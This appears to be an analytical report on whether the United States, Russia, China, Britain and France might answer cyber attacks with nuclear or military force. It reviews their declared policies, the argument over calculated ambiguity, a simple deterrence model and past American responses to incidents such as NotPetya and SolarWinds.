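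The promise excludes every state with nuclear weapons. These include Russia, China, Britain and France, along with India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The promise also excludes treaty members that break their obligations, which matters mainly for Iran. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The reviews do not specify who judges compliance, so in practice the American government decides whether the promise covers Iran.

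In 2018 the Pentagon wrote separate deterrence strategies for Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, the four governments that Washington most often accuses of serious cyber operations. The promise excludes Russia, China and North Korea and may exclude Iran, so it does little to rule out nuclear retaliation against the most likely suspects. It matters more for countries that an attacker might use as cover. If an attacker worked through computers in a non-nuclear state in good standing, and investigators wrongly traced the attack to that state, the promise would rule out a nuclear response against it.

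In 2010 the Obama administration reserved the right to adjust this promise if biological weapons became more dangerous. In 2018 the Pentagon extended the reservation to "non-nuclear strategic attack technologies", which could include cyber capabilities. Lewis calls this an "expansive warning" to non-nuclear states that they might lose their protection. The Trump administration did not withdraw that protection from any state, and the 2022 statement of the promise has no such reservation. But the promise is national policy, not a treaty commitment, so a president could change it even without a reservation.

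### The argument over the 2018 wording

Supporters of the 2018 wording rely on three claims:

1. Some non-nuclear attacks could do harm comparable to that of a nuclear attack.
2. Other responses may not be enough to deter such attacks or deal with them.
3. Saying that a nuclear response is possible deters these attacks without making nuclear war more likely.

The claim about comparable harm is easiest to accept for a biological attack that starts an epidemic, and harder to accept for a cyber attack. Defense One cites a study of American infrastructure by the national academies of science and engineering. Granger Morgan, who helped lead it, said a large power cut could cover many states and last for weeks or longer, and that the number of deaths would depend on things like the weather. By comparison, a small nuclear weapon of 6 kilotons exploding over Moscow would kill some 40,000 people immediately.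 Defense One concluded that the worst cyber attack that experts thought credible would probably fall below the Pentagon's threshold.

The comparison shows that a cyber attack is unlikely to do as much damage as a nuclear one, but the Pentagon never required that much damage. Soofer spoke of thousands of casualties, and several weeks without power in a cold winter might cause that many, mostly indirectly. Even so, the officials did not press the point very hard. Weaver replied "Not sure I agree with that" when asked whether the danger of cyber attacks on physical systems was growing.

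The comparison of deaths matters much less for an attack on nuclear command and warning systems. Defense One accepted that, under the Pentagon's reasoning, interference with early-warning satellites might draw a nuclear response because it could be the first step in a nuclear strike. This is the strongest case for using nuclear threats against cyber attacks, if there is one, and it applies to a small set of military systems rather than to infrastructure in general.

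Thomas Countryman, a senior State Department official under Obama, complained that the Pentagon had not explained why America's "overwhelming" advantages in conventional and cyber forces were inadequate, CyberScoop reported. The Pentagon's answer in the 2018 review was that great powers had fought each other repeatedly when they had only conventional weapons, and that the two world wars had killed 80 to 100 million people. It added that no such war had occurred since the United States acquired nuclear weapons.

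That record concerns invasions and general wars, so it offers little evidence on whether a nuclear threat would deter a government from a cyber attack on a power grid if the prospect of air strikes did not. The Biden administration later conceded part of Countryman's point, acknowledging that some nuclear threats might not be credible and that non-nuclear options might work instead.

Lewis argued that after a cyber attack crippled nuclear command and control, the president would not have every weapon available and might not know which ones still worked. That would be a bad position from which to start a nuclear war. The Pentagon planned to modernise the command system, and in the 2018 review it argued that keeping some forces on alert meant an enemy could not be confident of destroying them by surprise. This partly answers Lewis, but it also weakens the case for nuclear retaliation. If the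 forces and their commanders can ride out the attack, the president has less need to retaliate with nuclear weapons and more time to find out who was responsible.

Critics objected most strongly to the claim that the wording would deter attacks without adding to the risk of nuclear war. Weaver said the purpose was to describe extreme circumstances more clearly, so that adversaries "don't miscalculate and cross that threshold unwittingly". American officials also briefed Russia and China shortly before publication, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Jim Mattis, the defense secretary, wrote in his preface that the approach "in no way" lowered the nuclear threshold and instead raised it. He argued that adversaries would be less willing to use a few nuclear weapons if they expected the consequences to be more than they could bear. The critics, however, were worried about when the United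 States would use nuclear weapons.

Ernest Moniz, Obama's energy secretary, thought the policy would "greatly increase the risks of miscalculation or blunder". He asked whether the government could quickly and confidently identify a country that had taken down much of the electrical grid. Lewis shared this doubt and asked what a president should do about an intrusion that failed and killed nobody but was clearly meant to disarm American forces. Officials replied that nothing in the policy was automatic. Rood's questions about context imply that officials would take time to answer them, and the Pentagon wrote in the review that any nuclear decision would follow a deliberative process. The promise of deliberation is reassuring for a blackout, but less so for an attack on warning systems that seems to come just before a missile attack.

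Both critics also feared that others would imitate the policy. Moniz named Russia, China, India and Pakistan as countries that might, and Lewis expected officials to keep adding threats to the category until "extreme" lost its meaning. In 2020 Russia announced that it might use nuclear weapons after an attack on sites its nuclear response depended on, but it had its own reasons and may not have been copying anyone. The 2022 review dropped the American list before later officials added to it.

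One weakness in the Pentagon's defence of the wording is that officials said they had added the two sentences because the old policy was too ambiguous, then defended the new one for keeping some ambiguity. A government can reasonably be clear about the kind of attack and vague about the response, but the 2018 paragraph is vague about both, since it sets no level of harm and its list of targets is open-ended. An adversary can learn from it that a cyber attack on nuclear command systems would be exceptionally dangerous, which is useful, though most governments probably assumed it already. The adversary learns much less about how harmful a blackout would have to be to lead to a nuclear response, or whether the threat of one is credible.

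### The nuclear strategy review of 2026

The second Trump administration decided not to produce a formal Nuclear Posture Review. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) on 3 March that he did not think one was planned. He called the declaratory policy of the first Trump term "very good" and promised a deeper classified review. Two weeks later another Pentagon official, Robert Kadlec, told a House subcommittee about this review, calling it a "nuclear strategy review". *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Kadlec said it would examine the problem of facing Russia and China at once, the pace of modernisation and whether existing programmes were sufficient. He did not list non-nuclear attacks among its subjects.

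Eric Edelman, Madelyn Creedon and three other specialists, several of whom had recommended such an exercise, called the 2026 review a "close hold mini review". They predicted in *Trump's Nuclear Review* (2026) that it would still have significant implications for how the United States thinks about deterrence.

Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, described the review's direction at a conference in Omaha on 5 August. Colby said the Pentagon would not publish the review, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). He wanted the president to have additional limited nuclear options, which probably means more short-range, lower-yield weapons. Correll told reporters that declaratory policy had not changed.

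It is unclear which policy he meant. No public document has replaced the 2022 review, but Colby had praised the first Trump administration's 2018 version, which has a longer list of non-nuclear attacks and a broader reservation about non-nuclear states. Allies and adversaries therefore cannot tell from what the two men said whether the 2018 list still represents American policy. The difference may not matter much in a crisis, because both texts allow a nuclear response to a grave enough non-nuclear attack.

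Neither official has publicly connected the new options with cyber attacks. Correll spoke of American capabilities ranging from "exquisite non-kinetic capability", a term that includes cyber operations, through conventional forces to a limited nuclear exchange. In that remark he discussed cyber operations as something the United States might use, not as something it needed to deter. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, noted that the officials gave little indication whether additional tactical weapons would be for starting a nuclear conflict or responding to one.

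The review could still affect how the United States might respond to a cyber attack, even if the declared policy stays the same. In 2018 Selva denied that the Pentagon wanted low-yield weapons to answer cyber attacks. In Omaha, Colby argued that a president with only very destructive options might plausibly refuse to use any. A smaller weapon makes refusal less certain, whatever the provocation, and so could make a nuclear threat against a non-nuclear attacker easier to believe and easier to carry out. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) asks whether the United States will rely more on threats to start a nuclear war in its regional defence strategy. In an earlier article, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), the association strongly opposed adding tactical weapons and said that more options for using them would increase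 the risk of nuclear war.

Liang reported that the review was still under way in September 2026. Its conclusions will inform the president's guidance on how the armed forces should plan to use nuclear weapons. This guidance, called employment policy, is normally secret, but the law requires the administration to give Congress a summary of any changes 60 days before they take effect.

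## What Russia, China, Britain and France have declared

American nuclear policy uses general phrases such as "extreme circumstances", whereas Russia publishes a list of conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. One of those conditions could cover cyber attacks, although none mentions them. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Britain and France openly say that they leave their thresholds vague.

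### Russia's nuclear principles of 2020 and 2024

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's current nuclear deterrence principles on 19 November 2024. The official English text is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). The principles replaced a June 2020 version, which CNA, an American research organisation, translated informally as *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020).

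In paragraph 19 of the current text, Russia lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. Four involve particular weapons: a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, an attack with weapons of mass destruction, aggression with conventional weapons that creates a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territory, and a massed launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the border. The other condition, 19(c), covers "actions by an adversary affecting elements of critically important state or military infrastructure" if disabling that infrastructure "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces".

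These words can cover a cyber attack. "Actions" is not limited to any weapon, so an operation that cut the general staff off from its missile units would qualify as clearly as bombing its headquarters. Russia also does not require any deaths or a minimum amount of damage.

The word "affecting" makes the condition broader still. Russia's test is what would happen if the site were disabled, and the attacker need not have disabled it. An intruder who altered one system at a command post and was removed within an hour might already have met the condition. Merely copying data is harder to describe as affecting the system, but the Russian officers who found the intruder might not know that the intruder had done nothing else.

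The words "state or military" also extend the condition to some civilian systems. A missile base may depend on an ordinary power station or telephone exchange, and Russia has not published a list of sites that matter to its nuclear forces. An attack meant only to black out a city could therefore meet the condition by accident. An attack on banks or hospitals would not normally meet it.

The 2020 condition was very similar, covering, in CNA's translation, "critically important state or military objects" whose loss "could lead to the disruption of retaliatory actions by nuclear forces". The change from "objects" to "elements of infrastructure" may bring in smaller or more scattered targets. The change from "could" to "would" seems to narrow the condition, but may only reflect a difference in translation.

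Russia made a clearer change to the condition on conventional aggression. In 2020, such aggression had to threaten "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The new threshold is lower and also protects Belarus. A cyber attack that caused a national blackout might well create a critical threat to Russia's sovereignty, but Russia would have to argue that computer code is a conventional weapon. In 2024, Russia also added attacks on "environmentally hazardous facilities" to the dangers that nuclear deterrence is meant to counter. A cyber attack on a chemical plant would fit that description, but these dangers are not conditions for nuclear use.

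Russia's declared list is narrower than the American one of 2018, which included civilian infrastructure whether or not nuclear forces depended on it. Both governments single out attacks on nuclear command.

The policy does not oblige Russia to act when a condition is met. The president decides, and one of its stated principles is to keep adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of any nuclear use. Physical attacks have already tested 19(c) to some extent. Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024, under the old text, and hit long-range bombers at several bases in June 2025, under the new one. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons either time. But Ukraine could not have destroyed Russia's ability to retaliate, so these cases are weak evidence of how Russia would react to a cyber attack that could.

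Under the principles, Russia also treats aggression by one member of an alliance as aggression by the whole alliance, and aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. If Russia decided that a Ukrainian cyber attack with American help amounted to aggression, it could hold both countries responsible. This fits Russia's 1995 promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless they attacked it in alliance with a nuclear state.

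Russia has also claimed a right to use conventional force. In a 2011 paper on military activity in the "information space", its defence ministry wrote that if a conflict there escalated into a crisis, Russia could defend itself by any means consistent with international law. The White House took much the same position that year.

### China's promise of no first use

China restated its nuclear policy on 27 November 2025 in a State Council Information Office white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and unconditionally promises never to use or threaten to use them against states or zones that have none. Because a cyber attack is not a nuclear attack, a nuclear response to one would be first use, which the policy forbids.

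The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) reproduces the same phrase from a Chinese defence white paper of July 2019, and China had used it as early as 1964, when it tested its first bomb. In January 1994 China proposed a treaty under which the other four recognised nuclear powers would make the same promise, and it raised the idea again in July 2024. So far only Russia has made the promise, in a joint declaration with China in 1994. If Russia still honours that declaration, its list of conditions does not apply to a Chinese cyber attack.

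The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the white paper China's most definitive statement on nuclear weapons in about 20 years, but says it explains little about why the arsenal is growing. The UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2026) estimates that China has around 600 warheads and will more than double that number by 2035. A larger arsenal is compatible with China's promise of no first use, because a state that plans only to retaliate needs enough weapons for some to survive an attack, but it would also make the promise easier to break.

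In a different chapter, China says it will take "all necessary measures to address cyberattacks against its critical infrastructure". This closely resembles the American phrase of 2011, "all necessary means". The White House listed military force among those means, but China does not specify its measures, define critical infrastructure or say how much damage would prompt a response. China also says it is improving its ability to attribute attacks, collect evidence and deter conflict in cyberspace.

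### China on self-defence in cyberspace

China accepts that the UN Charter, which includes the right of self-defence, applies in cyberspace, but it has avoided saying explicitly that this right applies there. In the white paper, it takes a "prudent approach" to applying the law of armed conflict, the rules on how states may fight. In a 2019 submission to a UN working group, it had urged the same caution about the law on when states may resort to force, and argued that nobody should recognise cyber war as lawful. It was reportedly among the governments that resisted a reference to self-defence in the UN talks that failed in 2017.

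Chinese diplomats argue that detailed rules for fighting in cyberspace would make such fighting seem normal. China may also not want to help build a legal case for American retaliation, since the United States often accuses it of hacking. That would be a sensible concern for any government in its position.

China can oppose the language without giving up the right. It describes its defence policy as "striking only after being attacked". To apply that policy to computer networks, it must have some idea of what counts as being attacked, but it has not published one.

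### Whether no first use would survive an attack on nuclear forces

China would find the promise hardest to keep if a non-nuclear attack threatened its ability to retaliate. Suppose that, during a war over Taiwan, a cyber attack cut Chinese leaders off from some of their missile brigades while American aircraft were bombing nearby bases. If the leaders waited, they might lose the weapons their whole policy depends on.

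Caitlin Talmadge argued in International Security in 2017 that an American campaign against China's conventional forces could lead China to use nuclear weapons. The campaign might also damage nuclear forces, and Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them even if it was not. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, writing in the same journal in 2015, were more confident in China's no-first-use policy. They expected China to keep a strategy based on retaliation, but to allow limited ambiguity about its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon goes further in its annual reports on China's military. It judges that Chinese strategy probably includes considering a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatens the survival of China's nuclear forces or their command. The Pentagon has intelligence that scholars lack, but it also has an interest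 in describing China as dangerous.

China repeated the words "under any circumstances" in 2025, but the scholars were already arguing about a promise that contained them, so the repetition adds little evidence. China's military plans may matter more. According to the white paper, China is improving the survivability of its nuclear forces, which should reduce the pressure to use them early. It is also improving early warning and "rapid response", which both rely on networks that an enemy might attack.

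### What a potential attacker can learn from China's silence

China's declared policy rules out a nuclear response to a cyber attack. This assurance is most reliable for attacks on targets far removed from its nuclear forces, and least reliable for attacks on networks those forces share with other users.

China has said almost nothing publicly about when it might respond to a cyber attack with conventional force. American and European governments have published examples and tests that give an attacker at least a rough idea of what they would regard as an armed attack. China has published no such threshold, and it has neither accepted nor rejected the French view that economic damage can qualify a cyber attack as an armed attack. An attacker therefore could not safely assume that an operation without casualties would stay below China's threshold.

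China's silence does not suggest tolerance, because it claims a sovereign right to protect its systems and data from "threats, interference, attacks, theft and destruction", which covers both espionage and sabotage. It could present a wide range of operations as violations and then choose how seriously to take them. An attacker would have to guess China's response from intelligence, China's past behaviour and whatever Chinese officials said in private.

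### Britain and "emerging technologies"

Britain's current wording dates from March 2021. The *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* says the UK would consider using nuclear weapons "only in extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defence of NATO allies. The government promised not to use them against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unless they are in material breach of their non-proliferation obligations. It reserved the right to review this promise if future threats made that necessary, including threats from chemical and biological weapons or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact".

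Under the review, before considering a nuclear response to hacking, the government would have to decide that a technology threatened harm on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, and then withdraw or narrow its promise. Even then, it would consider nuclear use only in extreme circumstances. Some newspapers concluded that Britain might answer hacking with a nuclear strike, but Ciaran Martin, who had helped draft the national cyber security strategy, correctly replied in Prospect that the review "says no such thing" (Martin, 2021).

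It is less clear whether "emerging technologies" include cyber capabilities. The War Zone's *The UK Says It Could Now Use Nuclear Weapons Against Threats* reports that an unnamed government source included both cyber capabilities and AI. In RUSI's *Britain changes policy so it can use nuclear weapons*, the think tank's Tom Plant said he would not read the phrase as covering "cyber-attacks in isolation", partly because cyber technology had already "pretty substantially emerged". He thought the government meant combinations of technologies that might together create new dangers.

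The UK government's *Nuclear Myths BUSTING THE TOP 10 IR NUCLEAR MYTHS* states, "We are not considering using our nuclear deterrent to deter cyber-attacks." This is the plainest statement on the subject from any of the five governments. However, it describes only current policy, and the document, a set of questions and answers published online with its editors' queries still in the text, has much less standing than the review. The next lines also reserve nuclear weapons for "the most extreme threats" that nothing else can deter, and a future government could argue that a catastrophic cyber attack had become one of those.

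The argument over emerging technologies also distracted from the most likely attackers, Russia, China and North Korea. Britain's promise never covered them, so reviewing it would not change their position. If Russia caused a lethal blackout in Britain, the prime minister would only have to decide whether this was an extreme circumstance of self-defence, and Britain is "deliberately ambiguous" about what that means.

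The reservation has survived a change of government. Ministers said in the 2023 update of the review that the promise "remains unchanged", as quoted by the European Leadership Network (2023), which complains that the policy developed without public debate. The Labour government repeated the reservation almost word for word in its *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), which it sent to the other treaty members that March. Its later booklet on the deterrent omits both the promise and the reservation, but this is weak evidence of a change because the booklet is only meant as a summary.

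### France and its vital interests

France says that its nuclear weapons protect its "vital interests" but declines to define those interests fully. President François Hollande mentioned sovereignty, territory and population in a 2015 speech at Istres. The defence committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, says the remaining ambiguity is deliberate.

France's 2013 defence white paper describes nuclear deterrence as protecting the country's vital interests from any state aggression, wherever it comes from and whatever form it takes. This includes cyber attacks by states, but not those by criminals or activists acting alone. The president would decide whether an attack had harmed vital interests. In 2015, President Hollande promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that keep their non-proliferation obligations.

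France holds that economic damage alone can amount to an armed attack, but this legal view concerns self-defence in general. It does not show that France considers its economy a vital interest that it would use nuclear weapons to defend, though French nuclear policy does not rule this out.

President Emmanuel Macron revised France's nuclear policy in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026. The French Ministry of Armed Forces lists three changes: a larger arsenal, a "forward deterrence" that puts the European side of France's vital interests into practice, and more support from conventional forces across Europe. CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* describes the increase in warheads as the first since 1992. None of these changes is specifically about cyber attacks.

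France has held since 1972 that events outside its territory can affect its vital interests, as Fayet (2026) points out in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*. Macron made this position more concrete but did not define its limits. A state planning a cyber attack that would paralyse Germany or Poland therefore has slightly more reason than before to wonder whether France might respond with nuclear weapons.

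Macron also kept the option of a nuclear warning, which Barone (2026), in *More warheads, less transparency*, describes as a single strike that France would not repeat, meant to show an enemy that it had crossed a critical threshold. Such a warning suits an ongoing invasion, because the invader can still stop, but it is much less suited to a cyber attack if the damage is already done and France is still working out who did it.

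### The five nuclear powers compared

The third column is an interpretation of each government's words, and the government concerned might read them differently.

| State and main text | Does its nuclear policy name cyber attacks? | Does it cover them by implication? | Does it exclude nuclear use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 review | Not in the paragraph on when it would use nuclear weapons | Yes, if the attack has "strategic effect" | Only against non-nuclear treaty members that keep their obligations |
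| Russia, 2024 principles | No | Yes, if the attack affects sites on which nuclear retaliation depends | Not in this text; older promises cover China (1994) and, with an exception for allies of nuclear states, non-nuclear treaty members (1995) |
| China, 2025 white paper | No; a separate chapter promises "all necessary measures" against them | No | Yes, unless the enemy has used nuclear weapons first; some analysts doubt this would hold after an attack on China's nuclear forces |
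| Britain, 2021 review, reservation repeated in 2025 | No; a government document of 2021 denied considering nuclear weapons to deter them | Possibly, as an "extreme" case of self-defence | Only against non-nuclear treaty members not in material breach, and Britain may review this |
| France, 2013 white paper and speeches of 2015 and 2026 | Not in its usual description of vital interests | Yes, if a state's attack harms vital interests | Only against non-nuclear treaty members that keep their obligations |

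## Why the threats are vague, and whether the record makes them believable

China has ruled out a nuclear response to a cyber attack. On almost every other point, the major powers have left themselves a choice by deliberately not saying which attacks they would answer with force, or how much they would use. Strategists call this calculated ambiguity. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, credits the term to James Baker, the American secretary of state during the Gulf War of 1991. The United States had given up biological weapons and was giving up chemical ones, so it could not threaten to answer such weapons in kind. Officials wanted enemies to fear a nuclear response without promising one. William Cohen, a later defense secretary, said in 1998 that ambiguity kept a possible attacker "unsure of what our response would be".

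The 1991 threat over chemical attacks was vague only about the response, since everyone knew what a chemical attack was. With cyber attacks, governments have usually been vague about both the response and what would trigger it. Whether an operation qualifies depends on how much harm it does, and nobody has specified the amount.

### Vague warnings and clear lines

The usual argument for vagueness is that attackers could safely stay below a published threshold. If the United States announced that it would use force only after a cyber attack that killed 100 people, an attacker could plan one that killed nobody but cost billions of dollars. This was Jens Stoltenberg's reason for keeping NATO's threshold vague.

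Vagueness also leaves a government free to hold back. When somebody crosses a publicly declared line, the government has to act or lose credibility, even if it would rather not, perhaps because the evidence is weak or the attacker has nuclear weapons. A president who has only promised to consider all options can impose sanctions and still claim to have kept the promise.

One argument for clear lines is that attackers who want to avoid a war may cross a vague threshold by mistake. A clear line also commits the government that draws it, which makes the threat more believable. *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider 2019) says strong thresholds have features such as agreed definitions, a long record of being respected, and public red lines that are hard to abandon. Thresholds for cyber attacks have few of these features. No treaty sets one, and no government has drawn a numerical red line.

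Schneider adds that American strategy needs two thresholds. The United States runs operations inside other countries' networks and does not want those countries to respond with violence, but it also wants to deter devastating attacks on itself. Declaring that any hostile act might bring military force helps deter such attacks, but it undermines the effort to avoid violent responses to American operations, since other governments can make the same declaration. Her remedies include better defences and a promise of no first use, presumably of the most destructive cyber attacks.

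An earlier set of slides, *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider, 2018), proposed a compromise. The United States would try to deter less, but with more credible punishment. It would concentrate on states and on specific targets, and might stay ambiguous about how much harm would bring a response. Targets left off the list would lose some protection. But the approach would suit cyber attacks, because an attacker usually knows its target but may not be able to predict the damage. The NotPetya attack of 2017 hit Ukraine first and then spread to companies around the world, so even an attacker trying to respect a limit on harm might have broken it.

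### A condition for deterrence

People often say that deterrence depends on uncertainty about the response. Sagan disagrees: what counts is whether the punishment an attacker expects outweighs the gain. For cyber attacks it helps to split the chance of punishment in two, because the victim must first work out who was responsible. A threat then deters an attack when

a × r × C > B

where

- a is the chance that the victim correctly attributes the attack
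- r is the chance that the victim responds in the threatened way, once it has attributed the attack
- C is what that response would cost the attacker
- B is what the attacker expects to gain, after allowing for the effort involved and the risk of failure.

All four are the attacker's own estimates. Better defences lower B. Declarations are mainly meant to influence r and C, but these two can move in opposite directions, because a government is often less likely to inflict a more severe punishment.

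Suppose a state is considering a cyber attack that would close a rival's main port for a month. It values the result at 10 units and thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will identify it as the attacker. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Threatened response | a | r | C | a × r × C | Does it deter, if B = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy sanctions | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 | 16 | Yes |
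| Air strikes | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 5 | No |

Air strikes would hurt the attacker 25 times as much as sanctions, but the attacker thinks they are 80 times less likely, so the bigger threat deters less. The result is sensitive to small changes in r. If the attacker put the chance of air strikes above 2%, that threat alone would be enough to deter it. This is why some strategists think that even a barely believable nuclear threat is useful.

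The larger threat weakens deterrence only if it replaces or undermines the smaller one. A government that reserves "all necessary means" leaves an attacker to worry about both. If the attacker in the example expected sanctions with a probability of 80% and air strikes with a probability of 1%, the expected loss would be 21 units, more than either threat produces alone. Deterrence suffers when a government talks about missiles but does not prepare sanctions, or when an unfulfilled threat makes people doubt its other threats.

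Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, reach a similar result in a formal model. They find that a defender always benefits from gaining a means of retaliation more destructive than any it already had, but that a new, milder option can undermine deterrence, presumably because attackers expect the defender to choose it. They deliberately leave aside whether threats are credible, so the model does not count the damage to a government's reputation when it makes a threat and does not carry it out.

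The model is mainly about a, the chance of attribution. Several states might attack, and the defender has only imperfect evidence of which one did. If one state becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others have less to fear and become more aggressive too. Something like this happened at the 2018 Winter Olympics, where, according to American officials, Russian military intelligence carried out a cyber attack and laid a false trail to North Korea. North Korea was easy to blame because it already had a reputation for such attacks.

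Baliga and his colleagues conclude that a defender deters better if it commits itself in advance to retaliate, and that waiting for too much certainty can weaken deterrence. But they also conclude that it should not promise more retaliation after every sign of an attack, because some signs are false alarms or point to the wrong country. In 1998 the Pentagon discovered intrusions into its networks while it was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, and at first it blamed Iraq. A team sent to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions seemed to come from, found only a room of servers. The intruders were two sixteen-year-olds in San Francisco and an eighteen-year-old Israeli. An advance commitment to bomb the apparent attacker could have led the United States to bomb a country that had no part in the intrusions.

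### The warning to Iraq and the commitment trap

On 9 January 1991, about a week before the bombing of Iraq began, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that the United States would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields. He also wrote that it would hold Saddam directly responsible for terrorist attacks on the coalition. If Saddam ordered such things, Bush warned, "You and your country will pay a terrible price". The letter did not mention nuclear weapons. Secretary of State James Baker told Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that after a chemical attack the American people would demand vengeance and that the United States had the means to exact it. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the retaliation might include nuclear weapons.

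Bush was bluffing, because he had decided in December that he would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote in their memoirs that they had seen no point in undermining any deterrence the uncertainty might provide.

Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons. Senior Iraqis later said fear of nuclear retaliation had stopped them, and many American officials accepted this as proof that calculated ambiguity works. Sagan doubts it, because the Iraqi government had reasons to present itself as a victim of nuclear threats. Baker had also explicitly threatened to remove Iraq's leaders from power, and the government may have preferred the nuclear story to admitting that they feared for their own lives. Iraq also set fire to the oil fields and ordered terrorist attacks, two of the three things Bush had warned against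 in the same letter.

Sagan worries more about what happens when such a threat fails. He lists five things that make a threat credible: the interests at stake, the likely harm from counter-retaliation, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the damage to the leader's reputation from backing down. An enemy can estimate the first four without the threat, so making one should change only the last. The threat deters by increasing the damage to the president's reputation if he does nothing, which also makes him more likely to use nuclear weapons when he would otherwise have chosen not to. Sagan calls this the commitment trap.

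His best evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned in general terms of grave consequences if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When the missiles turned up in October, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He believed that even a vague warning had left him no choice but to respond, but it had not committed him to any particular response. He chose a naval blockade, although his staff had drafted a speech announcing an attack.

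This is also the main objection to Sagan's argument. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, asks why there should be a trap when nobody has promised a guaranteed nuclear response. Survey evidence on American voters supports him. In a fictional crisis with North Korea, a president who had threatened nuclear use outright lost approval by responding with conventional weapons, but one who had only hinted at it did not. A president might still feel trapped whatever voters think, and allies might judge differently.

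Vague threats are also hard to keep vague. In 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the Gulf, said publicly that the rules of the campaign would probably change if Iraq used weapons of mass destruction. A Marine general promised "something worse, something terrible", and later admitted he had made it up. Sagan thought the memoirs would make the problem worse, because future presidents would have to speak more plainly to avoid seeming to bluff again.

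A general declaration about cyber attacks does little to trap a president, because sanctions are enough to honour it. The danger is greater if a president warns a particular country about a particular attack during a crisis. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, described how this could go wrong in an essay for Gavin's *Policy Roundtable* on the 2018 nuclear review. If Russia or China disabled American early-warning satellites in a conventional war, the attack would probably kill nobody, while a nuclear reply might lead to tens of millions of deaths. Moscow and Beijing could reasonably assume that no president would take that risk, and attack despite the warning. The president would then have to start a nuclear war or cast doubt on every other American nuclear threat. In a 2023 essay, Sagan proposed dropping ambiguous nuclear threats against cyber attacks and relying on deterrence by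 denial instead.

### What the United States has done after serious incidents

An attacker trying to estimate r would look at past responses. The table covers five well-known incidents and one from the 2026 war with Iran. SolarWinds was espionage, and Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that has gained access to American networks but is not publicly known to have disrupted them.

| Incident | Harm | Time to official attribution | American response |
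|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Thousands of computers wiped; emails and unreleased films published | 25 days, to North Korea | Sanctions in January 2015; charges against a programmer in 2018 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Data destroyed in Ukraine and at companies worldwide; losses of about $10 billion by a White House estimate | More than seven months, to the Russian military | Sanctions in 2018; charges against six officers in 2020 |
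| SolarWinds, 2020 | Espionage at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies | Three weeks to call it probably Russian; four months to name Russia's foreign intelligence service | Sanctions and the expulsion of ten diplomats in April 2021 |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Largest fuel pipeline to the East Coast shut for five days; local shortages | Three days, to a criminal gang | Recovery of part of the ransom; pressure on Russia to act against such gangs |
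| Volt Typhoon, made public in 2023 | Hidden access to power, water, transport and communications networks | Attributed to China when first made public; some of the access was years old | Public warnings; a court-approved operation to remove the group's code from hundreds of devices |
| Stryker, 2026 | Worldwide disruption at a medical device maker; hackers claimed to have wiped thousands of devices | Eight days, to Iran's intelligence ministry | Seizure of four internet domains, during a war already under way |

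The United States did not answer any of these attacks with a military strike. The size of the loss made little difference to the response. NotPetya cost far more than the attack on Sony, but both led to sanctions and, years later, to criminal charges against people whom American courts will probably never try.

Delays in attribution matter as much as the choice of punishment. The Trump administration blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, long after the damage was done. By then it would have been very hard to present a military strike as necessary self-defence. The quickest attribution, of the Colonial Pipeline attack, was to a criminal gang. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was behind it, although he thought Russia had some responsibility to deal with a gang based there.

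The table includes only responses the government has acknowledged, and others may be secret. Defense One's *How to Keep a Cyberattack from Turning into Nuclear War?* (2018) describes an American operation in September 2017 against networks used by North Korea's military intelligence agency as probably a warning. Secret retaliation can harm its target, but it does little to make the threats believable to other governments, which may never hear about it.

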